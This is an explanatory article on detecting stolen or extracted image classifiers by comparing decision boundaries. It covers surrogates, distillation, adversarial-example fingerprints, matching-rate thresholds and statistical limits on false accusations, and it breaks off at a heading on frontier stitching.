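# Detecting stolen classifiers by their decision boundaries

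## Decision boundaries, stolen models and how a match is judged

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and trucks, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. Training a good one can take proprietary data, expensive hardware and many failed attempts, but the finished model is easy to copy. An employee can steal the file, or a customer who pays for access can send the model inputs and train an imitation on its answers. The copy may then be used in someone else's online service, where the original model's owner can submit inputs and read the returned labels but cannot inspect the model itself.

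Since about 2019, researchers have tried to tell whether a suspect model derives from the owner's by comparing the two models' decision boundaries. These are the surfaces in the space of possible inputs where a classifier switches from one class to another. Two networks with the same training data and almost the same accuracy still have somewhat different boundaries, but researchers hope that a copy keeps the boundaries of the original.

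### Scores, boundaries and margins

For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes K scores, z₁(x) to z_K(x), called logits. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. (A final softmax step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.) Suppose an image scores 4.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and −2.0 for truck, so its label is cat. If we change the pixels gradually until cat and dog both score 4.0, the image lies on the boundary between them. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), an early ownership test that uses points near decision boundaries, defines the boundary as the set of every x at which two classes i and j have z_i(x) = z_j(x) and no other class scores higher.

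Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the boundary is a surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Random sampling would practically never hit an exact tie, because such ties fill a negligible part of that space. To find points near the boundary, an owner has to search for them, usually by following the gradient of the scores, the direction in which they change fastest.

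The word "margin" has two meanings in this literature. The logit margin of class y is a gap between scores:

g(x) = z_y(x) − (the largest z_k(x) among the other classes)

The logit margin is 0.2 for the cat above and zero on the boundary. The input-space margin is the length of the smallest change to x that produces a tie. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, compare the two definitions and warn that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger input-space margin. For example, multiplying every logit by ten makes each logit margin ten times as large without changing any label or moving the boundary.

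A short distance to the boundary also makes adversarial examples possible. These are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies them. To make one, an attacker looks for a small change that moves the input across the nearest part of the boundary. Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another, a tendency known as transferability. For an owner trying to identify stolen versions of a model, the ideal test input would be an adversarial example that transfers only to those versions, because one that fools every network for the task can't tell them apart from independently trained models.

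### Copies, surrogates and innocent models

The source model is the owner's classifier, and the suspect model is the one being tested. If the suspect is a modified copy, someone has taken the source's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and perhaps altered them by fine-tuning, which is further training, or by pruning, which deletes the weights that contribute least. The copy's decision boundary starts out identical to the source's, and only these alterations move it.

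A surrogate is made by model extraction, in which an attacker queries the source model and trains a new network on its answers. The attacker never sees the source's weights and may not know its architecture (the arrangement of its layers). An independent model is one that somebody trained for the same task without using the source's weights or answers. It may well share the source's architecture and public training data, but a fair test must not flag it as stolen.

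Surrogates are hard to detect because they receive only answers from the source model. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) note that a surrogate learns to fit the source's labels, including the wrong ones, while an independent model fits the true labels. If the attacker receives only labels and both networks train on the same inputs, their training sets differ only where the source is wrong. The source model in that work correctly classified 89.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. On new images of that sort, about 11 in 100 labels would differ between the two training sets. Each answer reveals more about the source if the service returns full probabilities instead of only labels.

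A surrogate can imitate its source well and still have a different decision boundary. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish accuracy, how often the surrogate is right, from fidelity, how often it gives the same label as the source. The two goals conflict wherever the source errs, since a faithful surrogate has to repeat the mistake. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A sketch in their paper shows an extracted boundary that agrees with the source on every data point but differs from the source's boundary between those points, where ownership tests tend to take their inputs. They also argue that no method that learns only from a source model's answers can be expected to reproduce it on all possible inputs. They support this partly with a theorem that, for deep networks with random weights,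 a broad family of learning methods needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth. Trained networks don't have random weights, so the theorem gives reason to doubt that a copy will be perfect but doesn't measure how much a real surrogate differs from its source.

Companies now report large-scale extraction, though of language models rather than classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes them to three rival laboratories that wanted to improve their own models. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs, with or without permission. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. Early evidence in Anthropic's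 *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that defences at the point of access can cut harvested data by around 90 to 99%. An attacker can still train a surrogate on the remaining data, so the owner needs some way to recognise it.

One way is to watermark the model in advance. A watermark is an identifying behaviour that the owner adds deliberately, for instance by training the network to give agreed wrong labels to a secret set of images. This lowers accuracy somewhat. Cao and colleagues cite a loss of half a percentage point from only 20 watermark images in a classifier for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Owners also cannot watermark a model that is already in use if they cannot retrain it. And extraction can produce a copy without the watermark, as happened with at least two early schemes that Lukas and colleagues mention. This is possible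 because an attacker's queries need not include anything resembling the secret images.

Fingerprinting does not change the model, so it cannot reduce accuracy. The owner takes the finished network, finds inputs on which its answers seem distinctive, and stores the inputs with the answers. However, the owner can use only the peculiarities that training happened to produce, and has to show that other networks lack them.

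### A toy example with three lines

Two dimensions are enough to show why the inputs should lie near the boundary. Let an input be a pair of numbers (u, v), and let the only classes be cat and dog. Each model has a straight line for its boundary, and answers "cat" below the line and "dog" above it:

- source model: v = u
- surrogate: v = 0.9u + 0.5
- independent model: v = 0.5u + 2.5

Real cats cluster around (8, 2) and real dogs around (2, 8). All three models label both clusters correctly, so ordinary test data cannot tell the models apart. The input (6, 8), which all three label a dog, reaches the source's boundary at (7, 7) when moved along the shortest route. The first four rows below follow the input along that route, and the last row is a point near another part of the boundary.

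| Input | Distance past the source's boundary | Source | Surrogate | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | not yet across | dog | dog | dog |
| (7.05, 6.95) | 0.07 | cat | dog | dog |
| (7.2, 6.8) | 0.28 | cat | cat | dog |
| (8, 6) | 1.41 | cat | cat | cat |
| (5.2, 4.8) | 0.28 | cat | cat | cat |

The point (7.2, 6.8) lies just across the source's boundary, where the surrogate gives the same answer as the source and the independent model does not. Lukas and colleagues call an adversarial example conferrable if it fools the source model and its surrogates in the same way but does not fool independent models. The point (8, 6) is too far past the boundary, and all three models answer "cat", so the answer no longer distinguishes them. The point (7.05, 6.95) is too close to the boundary, and the surrogate's small deviation from the source is enough to change the label. Along this route,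 the useful inputs lie between about 0.15 and 0.94 units beyond the source's boundary.

The last row shows that distance alone is not enough. The point (5.2, 4.8) lies exactly as far past the boundary as (7.2, 6.8), but all three lines cross at (5, 5), and the models agree near that crossing. An owner therefore needs points that are close to the boundary in places where independent models have their boundaries elsewhere. These points are easy to calculate when all three lines are known. In practice, the owner has the source model, can train some stand-ins for the other two, and must hope that the suspect resembles one group or the other.

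### The matching test

The owner sends the n fingerprint inputs to the suspect model, counts how many of its answers agree with the source model's, and divides by n to get the matching rate. The owner declares the suspect stolen if this rate reaches a threshold fixed beforehand.

A threshold can miss stolen models or flag independent ones. Persistence, which many papers call robustness, is the share of stolen models that the fingerprint still identifies after whatever the thief has done to them. Uniqueness is the share of independent models that it does not flag. Suppose three stolen models have matching rates of 90%, 80% and 60%, and three independent ones have rates of 70%, 50% and 40%. A threshold of 75% flags no independent models but misses one stolen model, so uniqueness is 100% and persistence is two thirds. Lowering the threshold to 55% catches all three stolen models but also flags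 one independent model, so persistence rises to 100% and uniqueness falls to two thirds.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about owners who accuse in bad faith, lists three ways to set the threshold for a match. A judge can train several independent models and use the highest matching rate among them. That makes theft hard to hide, but an innocent model only slightly more like the source than those in the sample will be judged stolen. The judge can instead use the lowest rate among a set of known surrogates. This threshold is usually higher, so it protects innocent models but can miss a stolen model that has been somewhat altered. The third option is the average over both groups, which Liu and colleagues think is the most sensible choice for real use. However, a court might reasonably care far more about avoiding false accusations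 than about catching every theft, or the reverse.

To compare fingerprints without settling on a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots thefts caught against false accusations as the threshold varies. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen stolen model has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent one. In the example above, the stolen model has the higher rate in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5. As Cao and colleagues point out, an AUC of 1 shows only that every stolen model has a higher matching rate than every independent one, not how much higher. A small gap may disappear when another suspect model is tested.

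Measured this way, the difference between copies and surrogates is still large. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared seven fingerprinting methods on image classifiers. Every method scored at least 0.999 on pruned copies. Scores on fine-tuned copies ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. On models distilled from the source's outputs, they ranged from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.76.

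### Why a hundred matches are not a hundred witnesses

A fingerprint often contains 100 inputs. If a suspect model matches the source on 80 of them, the evidence of theft is weaker than it would be if the answers were independent, because they all come from one network. Whatever makes that network resemble the source on one input is likely to do so on others.

Lukas and colleagues encountered this with their own fingerprint. Their independent models matched the source's answer more than 50% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. They suggest this is partly because networks tend to mix up the same classes. If an altered picture of a cat is no longer classified as a cat, almost any classifier is likely to label it a dog, and an altered automobile tends to be labeled a truck. Models trained on the same data were also more likely to share weaknesses.

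Suppose, as a made-up example, that independent models match half the fingerprint on average and the threshold is 75 matches out of 100. If each answer matched independently with probability one half, an innocent model would reach the threshold about three times in ten million. Now suppose instead that nine in ten independent models match each input with probability 45%, while the tenth happens to have learned much the same confusions as the source and matches with probability 95%. The average is still one half, but the tenth model will almost always reach the threshold, so the rate of false accusations is 10%.

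More queries are useful for measuring a suspect model's matching rate precisely, but they cannot show how often innocent models score that high. If any two answers from a randomly drawn model have correlation ρ, then n answers from that model estimate the average matching rate of independent models only as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) uncorrelated answers would. In the made-up case ρ is 0.09, so 100 queries are equivalent to about ten uncorrelated answers, and a million to about eleven.

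Some published error rates still rest on this assumption. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) presents a scheme for language models in which two correct replies to ten secret questions establish ownership. It assumes that each question has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accidental match and that the questions are independent, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.48 in 100,000. Without independence, the rate could be as high as 0.5%, more than a hundred times the published figure, because accidental matches might come in pairs. *FIT-Print* (2025), a fingerprint meant to withstand false claims, likewise bounds the probability of a false alarm over random test samples, whereas the owner needs to know the probability over models.

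For false accusations, then, the sample size is the number of independent models tried. Suppose an owner tests m of them and accuses none. The true rate of false accusation, p, need not be zero. If the models are a random sample of the innocent, the probability of m correct acquittals in a row is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

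Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers harm, and caution against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. Cao and colleagues used ten independent models for ImageNet, which gives a limit of about 26%, and 80 for each of two smaller image collections, which gives 3.7%. The 120 in the more recent tests by Yang and colleagues could bring the limit down to 2.5% at best. To get it below 1%, an owner would need to test 299 independent models without a single error, and to get it below 0.1%, almost 3,000. At a rate of 3.7%, an owner who screened 1,000 innocent models would accuse about 37 of them, though the same rate may seem tolerable for one lawsuit.

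Even these limits hold only if the owner fixed the threshold before looking at the m models, since a threshold set just above the highest innocent score will produce zero errors on those models even if the fingerprint is worthless. The limits also depend on which models were sampled. Of the 80 that Cao and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, ten were random forests, a quite different kind of classifier built from decision trees, with an accuracy of about 40%. Clearing those is weak evidence that the method would clear a competitor who trained the same architecture as the source on the same public data. Fifty of the 80 models fit that description, which gives a limit of 5.8%.

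## How alike are the boundaries of retrained and distilled networks?

A fingerprint can work only if surrogates differ less from the source near its boundary than independent models do. Several research groups have measured these differences to study why training runs are hard to repeat, or what a small network learns by imitating a larger one, rather than to test ownership.

### Training the same network twice

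Sarwate (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, lists several sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, the sampling of the data and parallel arithmetic on graphics processors. Two runs of the same script therefore produce different networks, even when their test accuracy is the same. Researchers call the share of inputs on which two such networks give different labels "churn".

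Very small differences in starting weights can be enough to give two networks different decision boundaries. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained pairs of convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. The networks in each pair began with almost identical weights, and the processors did the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time. Across 250 pairs, the two networks disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs on average, and bringing the starting weights closer together did not lower the figure. Even when the starting weights differed by the smallest amount the computer could store, 48% of pairs ended in different final configurations. Ly and Gong had corrupted half of the training labels, which made the task artificial. They report the same pattern for other architectures and for clean labels, but the 2.9% figure applies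 only to this case.

This is mostly good news for an owner, because nobody is likely to arrive at the same network by accident. Fine-tuning may be an exception. The paired networks did end up alike when trained with smaller steps, though they also performed worse. Many companies build classifiers by fine-tuning the same public, pretrained weights. If they use small training steps, their models could be more alike than two networks trained from scratch, even though neither company copied the other.

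Churn on ordinary test images is a poor measure of boundaries, because most of those images lie well inside the region of their class. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, looked at the space between images instead. They drew three training images at random, say an airplane, a frog and a bird. Three points determine a plane, and every point on this plane is a blend of the three pictures. They laid a grid of 2,500 points over the area around the images, had two networks label each point, and counted how often the labels agreed. The score for a pair of networks A and B is the average over 500 such planes:

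R(A, B) = average of (number of points where A and B give the same label / 2,500)

A score of 1 would mean that the two networks divide all the planes in the same way. The table gives the scores for networks of the same architecture that differ only in their training run, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. ResNet-18 and VGG are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT is a transformer, the kind of network also used for language, and works on patches of the image. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but has simpler layers. Adam and SGD are standard training algorithms, and SAM is an addition to SGD that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

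| Architecture | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| ViT | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD are each wrong on 4.7% of test images. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 9.4% of test images. On the planes, which are made of blends of images, they disagree on 16.3% of points. Comparing networks on blends therefore reveals differences that are missed by comparing them on test images. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how repeatable a boundary is. In these experiments, MLP-Mixer was more accurate than ViT, but its boundaries varied more from run to run.

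Somepalli and colleagues also compared networks of different architectures. The convolutional networks all had similar boundaries, with or without the shortcut connections that distinguish a ResNet from a VGG. ViT, MLP-Mixer and fully connected networks had boundaries that differed from those of the convolutional networks and from one another's. The boundaries of wider convolutional networks tended to change less when the networks were retrained, and those of the widest one tested changed least. So if the source is a wide convolutional network, the independently trained model most likely to be mistaken for a copy is another wide convolutional network.

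Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels and varied the width of a ResNet-18. Repeatability fell sharply at about a sixth of the usual width, where the network had barely enough capacity to fit every label. Its class regions broke into many small fragments, which changed from one run to the next. Much narrower and much wider networks had smoother regions and agreed more between runs. A source model with such fragments would be easy to tell apart from innocent models, but it would make more errors than a wider network, and a surrogate might not reproduce the fragments.

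Images of random pixels are much less useful for telling networks apart. DenseNet, another convolutional network, classified all of them as birds, while ViT classified them as frogs or automobiles. Somepalli and colleagues prove that any network whose output changes smoothly enough with its input must give nearly the same output on almost all such images. An owner might learn something about a suspect network's architecture from them, but if two DenseNets classify every such image as a bird, the owner can't tell from these results whether one is a copy of the other.

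These scores do not predict the matching rate of an innocent model on a real fingerprint. A fingerprint input usually lies a short distance from a real image, in the direction of the nearest boundary, and a plane through three random images will almost never contain that direction. The planes do show that the boundaries of independent networks differ enough that a fingerprint could use the differences, even when the networks share an architecture and a training set.

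### What a student takes from its teacher

Most of the evidence on surrogates comes from research on distillation, where the source is called the teacher and the surrogate the student. A student in these experiments usually trains on the teacher's training images and the true labels as well as the teacher's answers, but a thief may have neither the images nor the labels.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, use a linear classifier to explain why a teacher's scores should carry information about its boundary. With two classes, the classifier computes one score, w·x + b, and its boundary lies where that score is zero. If an input has m numbers, there are m + 1 unknowns, which are the m weights in w and the constant b. Each score the teacher returns gives one equation, so m + 1 suitably chosen inputs are enough to find w and b, and therefore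 the boundary.

If the teacher is the source from the earlier toy example, with boundary v = u and score u − v, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores 0, 1 and −1. These scores fix b at 0, the weight on u at 1 and the weight on v at −1, so the student has exactly the teacher's boundary. If the teacher returns only "cat" or "dog", each answer rules out some lines but leaves infinitely many. Deep networks are not linear, and no small number of queries will determine one in this way, but the example suggests why full probabilities should reveal more of the boundary than labels do.

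Somepalli and colleagues tested this on real networks with their planes. For each student, they trained a control with the same architecture and starting weights, but without the teacher. In almost every teacher-student pair, the distilled network agreed with the teacher more than the control did. This is a good comparison because the teacher's answers were the main difference between the student and its control.

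The size of the effect depends heavily on which inputs are tested. Ojha and colleagues used the same method on networks that read handwritten digits. They trained the teacher on plain grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted over photographs, but trained the students on grey digits only. On grey digits, similarity to the teacher was 0.911 for the independent student and 0.934 for a student distilled from the teacher's probabilities. On coloured digits, the figures were 0.416 and 0.671.

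The teacher had trained on coloured digits and the independent student had not, which makes the gap on them less impressive than it looks. The distilled student also read them much more accurately than the independent one (92% against 73%), so part of its similarity to the teacher came from being right more often. A competitor's network trained on coloured digits would surely have scored higher than 0.416. On grey digits, which all of the networks had trained on, distillation added only 2.3 points.

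In another experiment, a VGG19 teacher and two ResNet18 students, one independent and one distilled, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The teacher gave the same label as the independent student on 75.6% of ordinary validation images, and the same label as the distilled student on 77.2%. Agreement was 21.7% and 28.8%, respectively, on images repainted in other styles, and 33.6% and 37.6% on sketches. Distillation raised agreement more on these unusual images than on ordinary ones, perhaps because there was more room for it to rise.

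Ojha and colleagues found something similar when they changed the colours of photographs. An independent ResNet18 gave a photograph and its recoloured version the same label 71.3% of the time. After distillation from a teacher trained to ignore such changes, the rate rose to 82.1%, even though the student was not trained on recoloured photographs. With an ordinary teacher it rose only to 74.0%, so most of the gain came from what the first teacher had learned.

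This is encouraging for fingerprints, since a thief's queries will hardly ever include the fingerprint inputs. For a fingerprint to work, a surrogate has to inherit the source's answers on inputs it wasn't trained on, and these students did inherit some. However, many independent models are also insensitive to colour, and a fingerprint needs rarer traits.

### Images made to fool the teacher

Adversarial examples test more directly whether two networks have their boundaries in the same places. If a small change moves an image across the teacher's boundary, and the student's boundary is nearby, the same change should often move the image across the student's boundary too.

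Ojha and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet test images to fool each teacher, which worked for about 85% of them. They then counted how many of the successful images also fooled each independent and distilled student. They tried three kinds of distillation. In the first, the student imitates the teacher's output probabilities. In the second, called Hint, it imitates the activity of one of the teacher's middle layers. The third, called CRD, compares the two networks' features just before the final output. A thief who can only send queries could use only the first, because the others need access to the teacher's internal layers.

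| Network used to make the images | Student | Independent | Distilled from probabilities | Hint | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (teacher) | ResNet18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG19 (teacher) | VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VGG19 (teacher) | ResNet18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ViT (teacher) | ResNet18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| ResNet18 (not the teacher) | VGG11 | 69.0% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 70.6% |

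With convolutional teachers, imitating the probabilities raised the fooling rate by about seven or eight percentage points. The last row is a control that tests the VGG11 students of the VGG19 teacher on images made to fool an unrelated ResNet18. Here distillation raised the rate by less than two points, so the students had acquired their teacher's particular weaknesses and were only slightly easier to fool in general. When Ojha and colleagues picked distilled students that were no more accurate than the independent one, the teacher's images still fooled them more often, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the result. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the gain from imitating probabilities ranged from 6.8 to 17.4 points across three pairs of architectures.

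With a transformer as the teacher and a convolutional network as the student, the effect disappeared. Ojha and colleagues think the two designs are too different for current distillation methods to overcome. They did not test a convolutional teacher with a transformer student. Still, the result suggests that a thief's choice of architecture can matter as much as the number of queries. It rests on only one teacher and two students for each method, which is too few to conclude that distillation never transfers anything between such networks.

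The table also shows a worse problem for owners, which is that related architectures can make two networks more alike than copying does. Images made on VGG19 fooled the independently trained VGG11 62.3% of the time, but fooled the ResNet18 students distilled from VGG19 only 43.0% to 49.0% of the time. Any threshold low enough to catch those students would also have wrongly flagged VGG11 as a copy.

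Ojha and colleagues used these images without selecting among them, and an owner can do better. The fooling rate counts any change of label, whereas a matching test counts only the label the source gives, which may be more distinctive. An owner can also make many adversarial examples and search for those that transfer only to surrogates. But the unselected images are a weak starting point, which fits with the poor scores on distilled models that Yang and colleagues reported.

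The method of distillation also affects how much of the teacher's weakness a student inherits. Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression*, compared nine methods on small photographs, using only images that both networks had classified correctly before the attack. The teacher's adversarial examples transferred best to students that had copied its attention maps, which record where in an image a network's internal activity is strongest. They transferred next best to students trained on inputs close to the teacher's boundary, and clearly less well to students that simply imitated the teacher's probabilities.

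Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that imitating probabilities may make a network harder to fool. If so, imitation moves the student's boundary towards the teacher's, which should help the teacher's adversarial examples to transfer, but it may also move the boundary further from the images, which should hinder them. A low transfer rate is then compatible with a fairly close copy. Unfortunately for an owner, attention maps transfer the most, and a thief with only query access can't see them.

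Stronger adversarial examples would not help an owner identify stolen copies, because they fool innocent models too. *Teach Me to Trick* (Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri, 2025) distilled two teachers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, into small students and made adversarial examples on all of these networks. It then tested the examples on GoogLeNet, which had been trained separately, without the answers of any of these models. The changes to the images were fairly large, about 25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Examples from the ResNet-50 fooled GoogLeNet 93% of the time, those from the DenseNet 91%, and those from the best student 95%. Such images would be useless as fingerprints, for the same reason as the point too far past the boundary in the toy example.

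The distillation settings also changed these rates. When Pradhan and colleagues flattened the teachers' probabilities before training, so that the leading class stood out less, the students' examples transferred less well to GoogLeNet. Adding the true labels to the training improved transfer in most cases. Two surrogates of the same source can therefore have different weaknesses just because their makers chose different training settings.

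### When the thief has the wrong images

A thief often has no access to the kind of images the source was trained on. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, simulated this with a classifier for photographs of house numbers. They queried it with shrunken ImageNet photographs, which show other things, and trained a surrogate with a different architecture on the probabilities it returned. The surrogate gave the same label as the source on 57.5% of house-number test images after 15,000 queries and on 84.8% after 50,000.

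This surrogate repeated between 14% and 57% of its source's mistakes, a range we can work out from their accuracies and how often they agreed. The source was right on 96.14% of the test images and the surrogate on 84.29%, and they agreed on 84.84%. Agreement is 0.55 points higher than the surrogate's accuracy, and this difference equals the share of images where both make the same mistake minus the share where only the surrogate is right. Both shares fall within the 3.86% of images that the source gets wrong, so the shared mistakes must make up between 0.55% and about 2.2% of the test set. Since copied mistakes are one of the few things that separate a surrogate from an honest competitor, even 50,000 queries may have transferred rather little of what an owner would look for.

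Khaled and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made on the source fooled the surrogates less often than the source itself. They suggest this may be because the surrogates were trained on unrelated images. The finding is consistent with Ojha and colleagues, whose students were also harder to fool than their teachers, but easier to fool than independent students. Khaled and colleagues had no independent model for comparison, so we can't determine from their result whether the surrogates inherited anything. But it does show that owners can't expect a surrogate to fail wherever its source fails.

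The main subject of their paper was adversarial training, in which the owner adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data to make the model harder to fool. This generally made the source easier to extract. With 15,000 queries, agreement rose from 57.5% for the unprotected model to as much as 65.8% for a protected one. With 50,000, it rose from 84.8% to as much as 87.4%, though one of the eight protected models fell slightly below the unprotected one. The surrogates also inherited the resistance to adversarial examples. An owner can't use this resistance as a signature, because any competitor's adversarially trained model will have it. It may even make fingerprinting harder, if fewer small changes to an image can make a surrogate give the source's wrong answer.

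### Why high fidelity settles so little

Jagielski and colleagues sketched a surrogate that agrees with its source on every data point but not between them. A one-dimensional example shows how such differences can affect a matching test. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the source labels those below 0.50 A and those above it B. The owner's fingerprint consists of four inputs just above the boundary (0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54), all of which the source labels B.

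| Model | How it differs from the source | Fidelity | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surrogate | changes from A to B at 0.55 | 95% | 0% |
| Second surrogate | answers A between 0.90 and 0.95 | 95% | 100% |
| Independent model | changes from A to B at 0.45 | 95% | 100% |

All three models agree with the source on 95% of inputs, but this fidelity score doesn't show where they disagree. The first surrogate fails the matching test completely because the 5% of inputs on which it disagrees happen to include the fingerprint. The independent model passes because its boundary has moved the other way.

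The same is true in general. Let q be the share of ordinary inputs that lie near the boundary, a the agreement on those, and b the agreement on all others. Fidelity is then

F = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose q is 1% and F is 95%. If the surrogate never agrees with the source near the boundary, b must be 96.0%, and if it always agrees there, b must be 94.9%. So a can take any value from 0 to 100% while b barely changes. For fingerprint inputs, q is practically zero, because an owner constructs them and they would hardly ever turn up among ordinary images. Even 100% fidelity on a test set would therefore not establish how often the surrogate agrees with the source on fingerprint inputs.

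Most surrogates cannot have a high matching rate very close to the source's boundary. If two nearly identical inputs lie on opposite sides of that boundary, the source gives them different labels. Unless its own boundary also passes between them, the surrogate gives both the same label and can match the source on only one. Over many such pairs, its matching rate is at most 50%, however closely it matches the source elsewhere.

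Small changes to an image can make a real teacher and student disagree in this way. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that both networks recognised with high confidence. After each pixel was changed by at most 0.1, the teacher still classified the image as a 3, but the student classified it as an 8. The paper proposes a stricter standard than fidelity, under which each of the student's class probabilities must differ from the teacher's by at most some δ for every input within a given distance of the image.

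Even this standard guarantees the same label only where the teacher's most probable class leads the runner-up by more than 2δ. The student's probability could be δ lower for the leading class and δ higher for the runner-up, which would erase a lead of 2δ. If δ is 0.05, the teacher's lead must be more than ten percentage points. The lead is zero on the boundary, so no tolerance above zero can guarantee agreement there.

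Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied how many different surrogates are compatible with high fidelity. They used each of two attacks to extract one surrogate from each of seven source models. They then generated thousands of variants of each surrogate by dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, in this case between 1% and 10%. The variants stayed close to the source in overall fidelity, and they examined how much the variants' individual answers differed.

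Two of their measures, discrepancy and ambiguity, are easy to confuse. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with the original surrogate. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the surrogate. For example, if there are ten inputs and each of three variants changes the answer to just one, a different one for each variant, discrepancy is 10% and ambiguity is 30%.

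The table gives results for five of the seven tasks. The first three use US census data to make predictions about people. Where results differ between the two attacks, the range covers both. The discrepancy and ambiguity for the census tasks are for dropout of up to 3%.

| Task | Fidelity to the source | Discrepancy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | above 91% with one attack, mostly above 85% with the other | 8–10% | 20–74% |
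| Employment | about 94–95% or higher | 3.8–5% | 28–65% |
| Moved house in the past year | above 94% | close to 0 | 40–100% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (dropout up to 10%) | about 96% | below 4.4% | 30–74% |
| Sentiment of financial news (dropout up to 3%) | about 92–94% | no figure in the text | 14–32% |

Baltz and colleagues conclude that high fidelity does not make a stolen model interchangeable with its source, and the discrepancy figures support this. On the income task, replacing one stolen model with another of similar fidelity could change the prediction for up to one person in ten.

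The ambiguity figures are more dramatic, but they depend heavily on the number of variants. Most tasks had 5,000 at each level of dropout. If each variant changed the answer to a random 0.1% of inputs, the share of inputs whose answer changed in at least one variant would be 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. Ambiguity can therefore be close to 100% even when every variant is nearly identical to the original surrogate, as apparently happened on the task about moving house. Discrepancy matters more to an owner, who tests one suspect at a time.

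All the variants for a given source and attack also come from a single extracted surrogate. A thief who repeated the extraction would start with new random weights and might send other queries, so the resulting network could differ from the first by more than dropout suggests. Baltz and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the variety for this reason. They also gave the thief the source's own architecture, which should make surrogates more alike. On the other hand, switching off random parts of a network damages it slightly, and a thief would have no reason to use the damaged version. The experiment shows that different surrogates with high fidelity exist, but not how much surrogates from separate thefts would differ. It also does not show whether such surrogates share adversarial examples, which matters most to an owner.

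An owner can estimate how often the fingerprint would miss a stolen copy by repeating the extraction several times. The earlier formula for false accusations also applies to missed thefts. If an owner extracts 20 surrogates and the fingerprint detects all of them, the 95% upper limit on the share it would miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This limit holds only for surrogates made in the same way as those 20, and a thief may use different images or a different architecture.

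## IPGuard: recognising a modified copy from points near the boundary

A modified copy starts with its source's boundary, so it should be easier to recognise than a surrogate, which has to learn the boundary from the source's answers. Cao and colleagues tested IPGuard, first released in 2019 and published in 2021, on modified copies. The owner searches for points just across the source's boundary and uses them in the matching test. The test needs only labels from the suspect, so it works on services that hide their probabilities.

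Cao and colleagues start from the claim that a classifier's boundary uniquely represents it. For labels, this is true almost by definition, because the boundary and the class on each side of it determine the label of every input. The boundary does not determine the scores, so two networks with different weights can share a boundary. The claim also leaves open whether separately trained networks differ at the hundred or so points an owner checks, which has to be tested by experiment.

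### Frontier stitching, an earlier watermark

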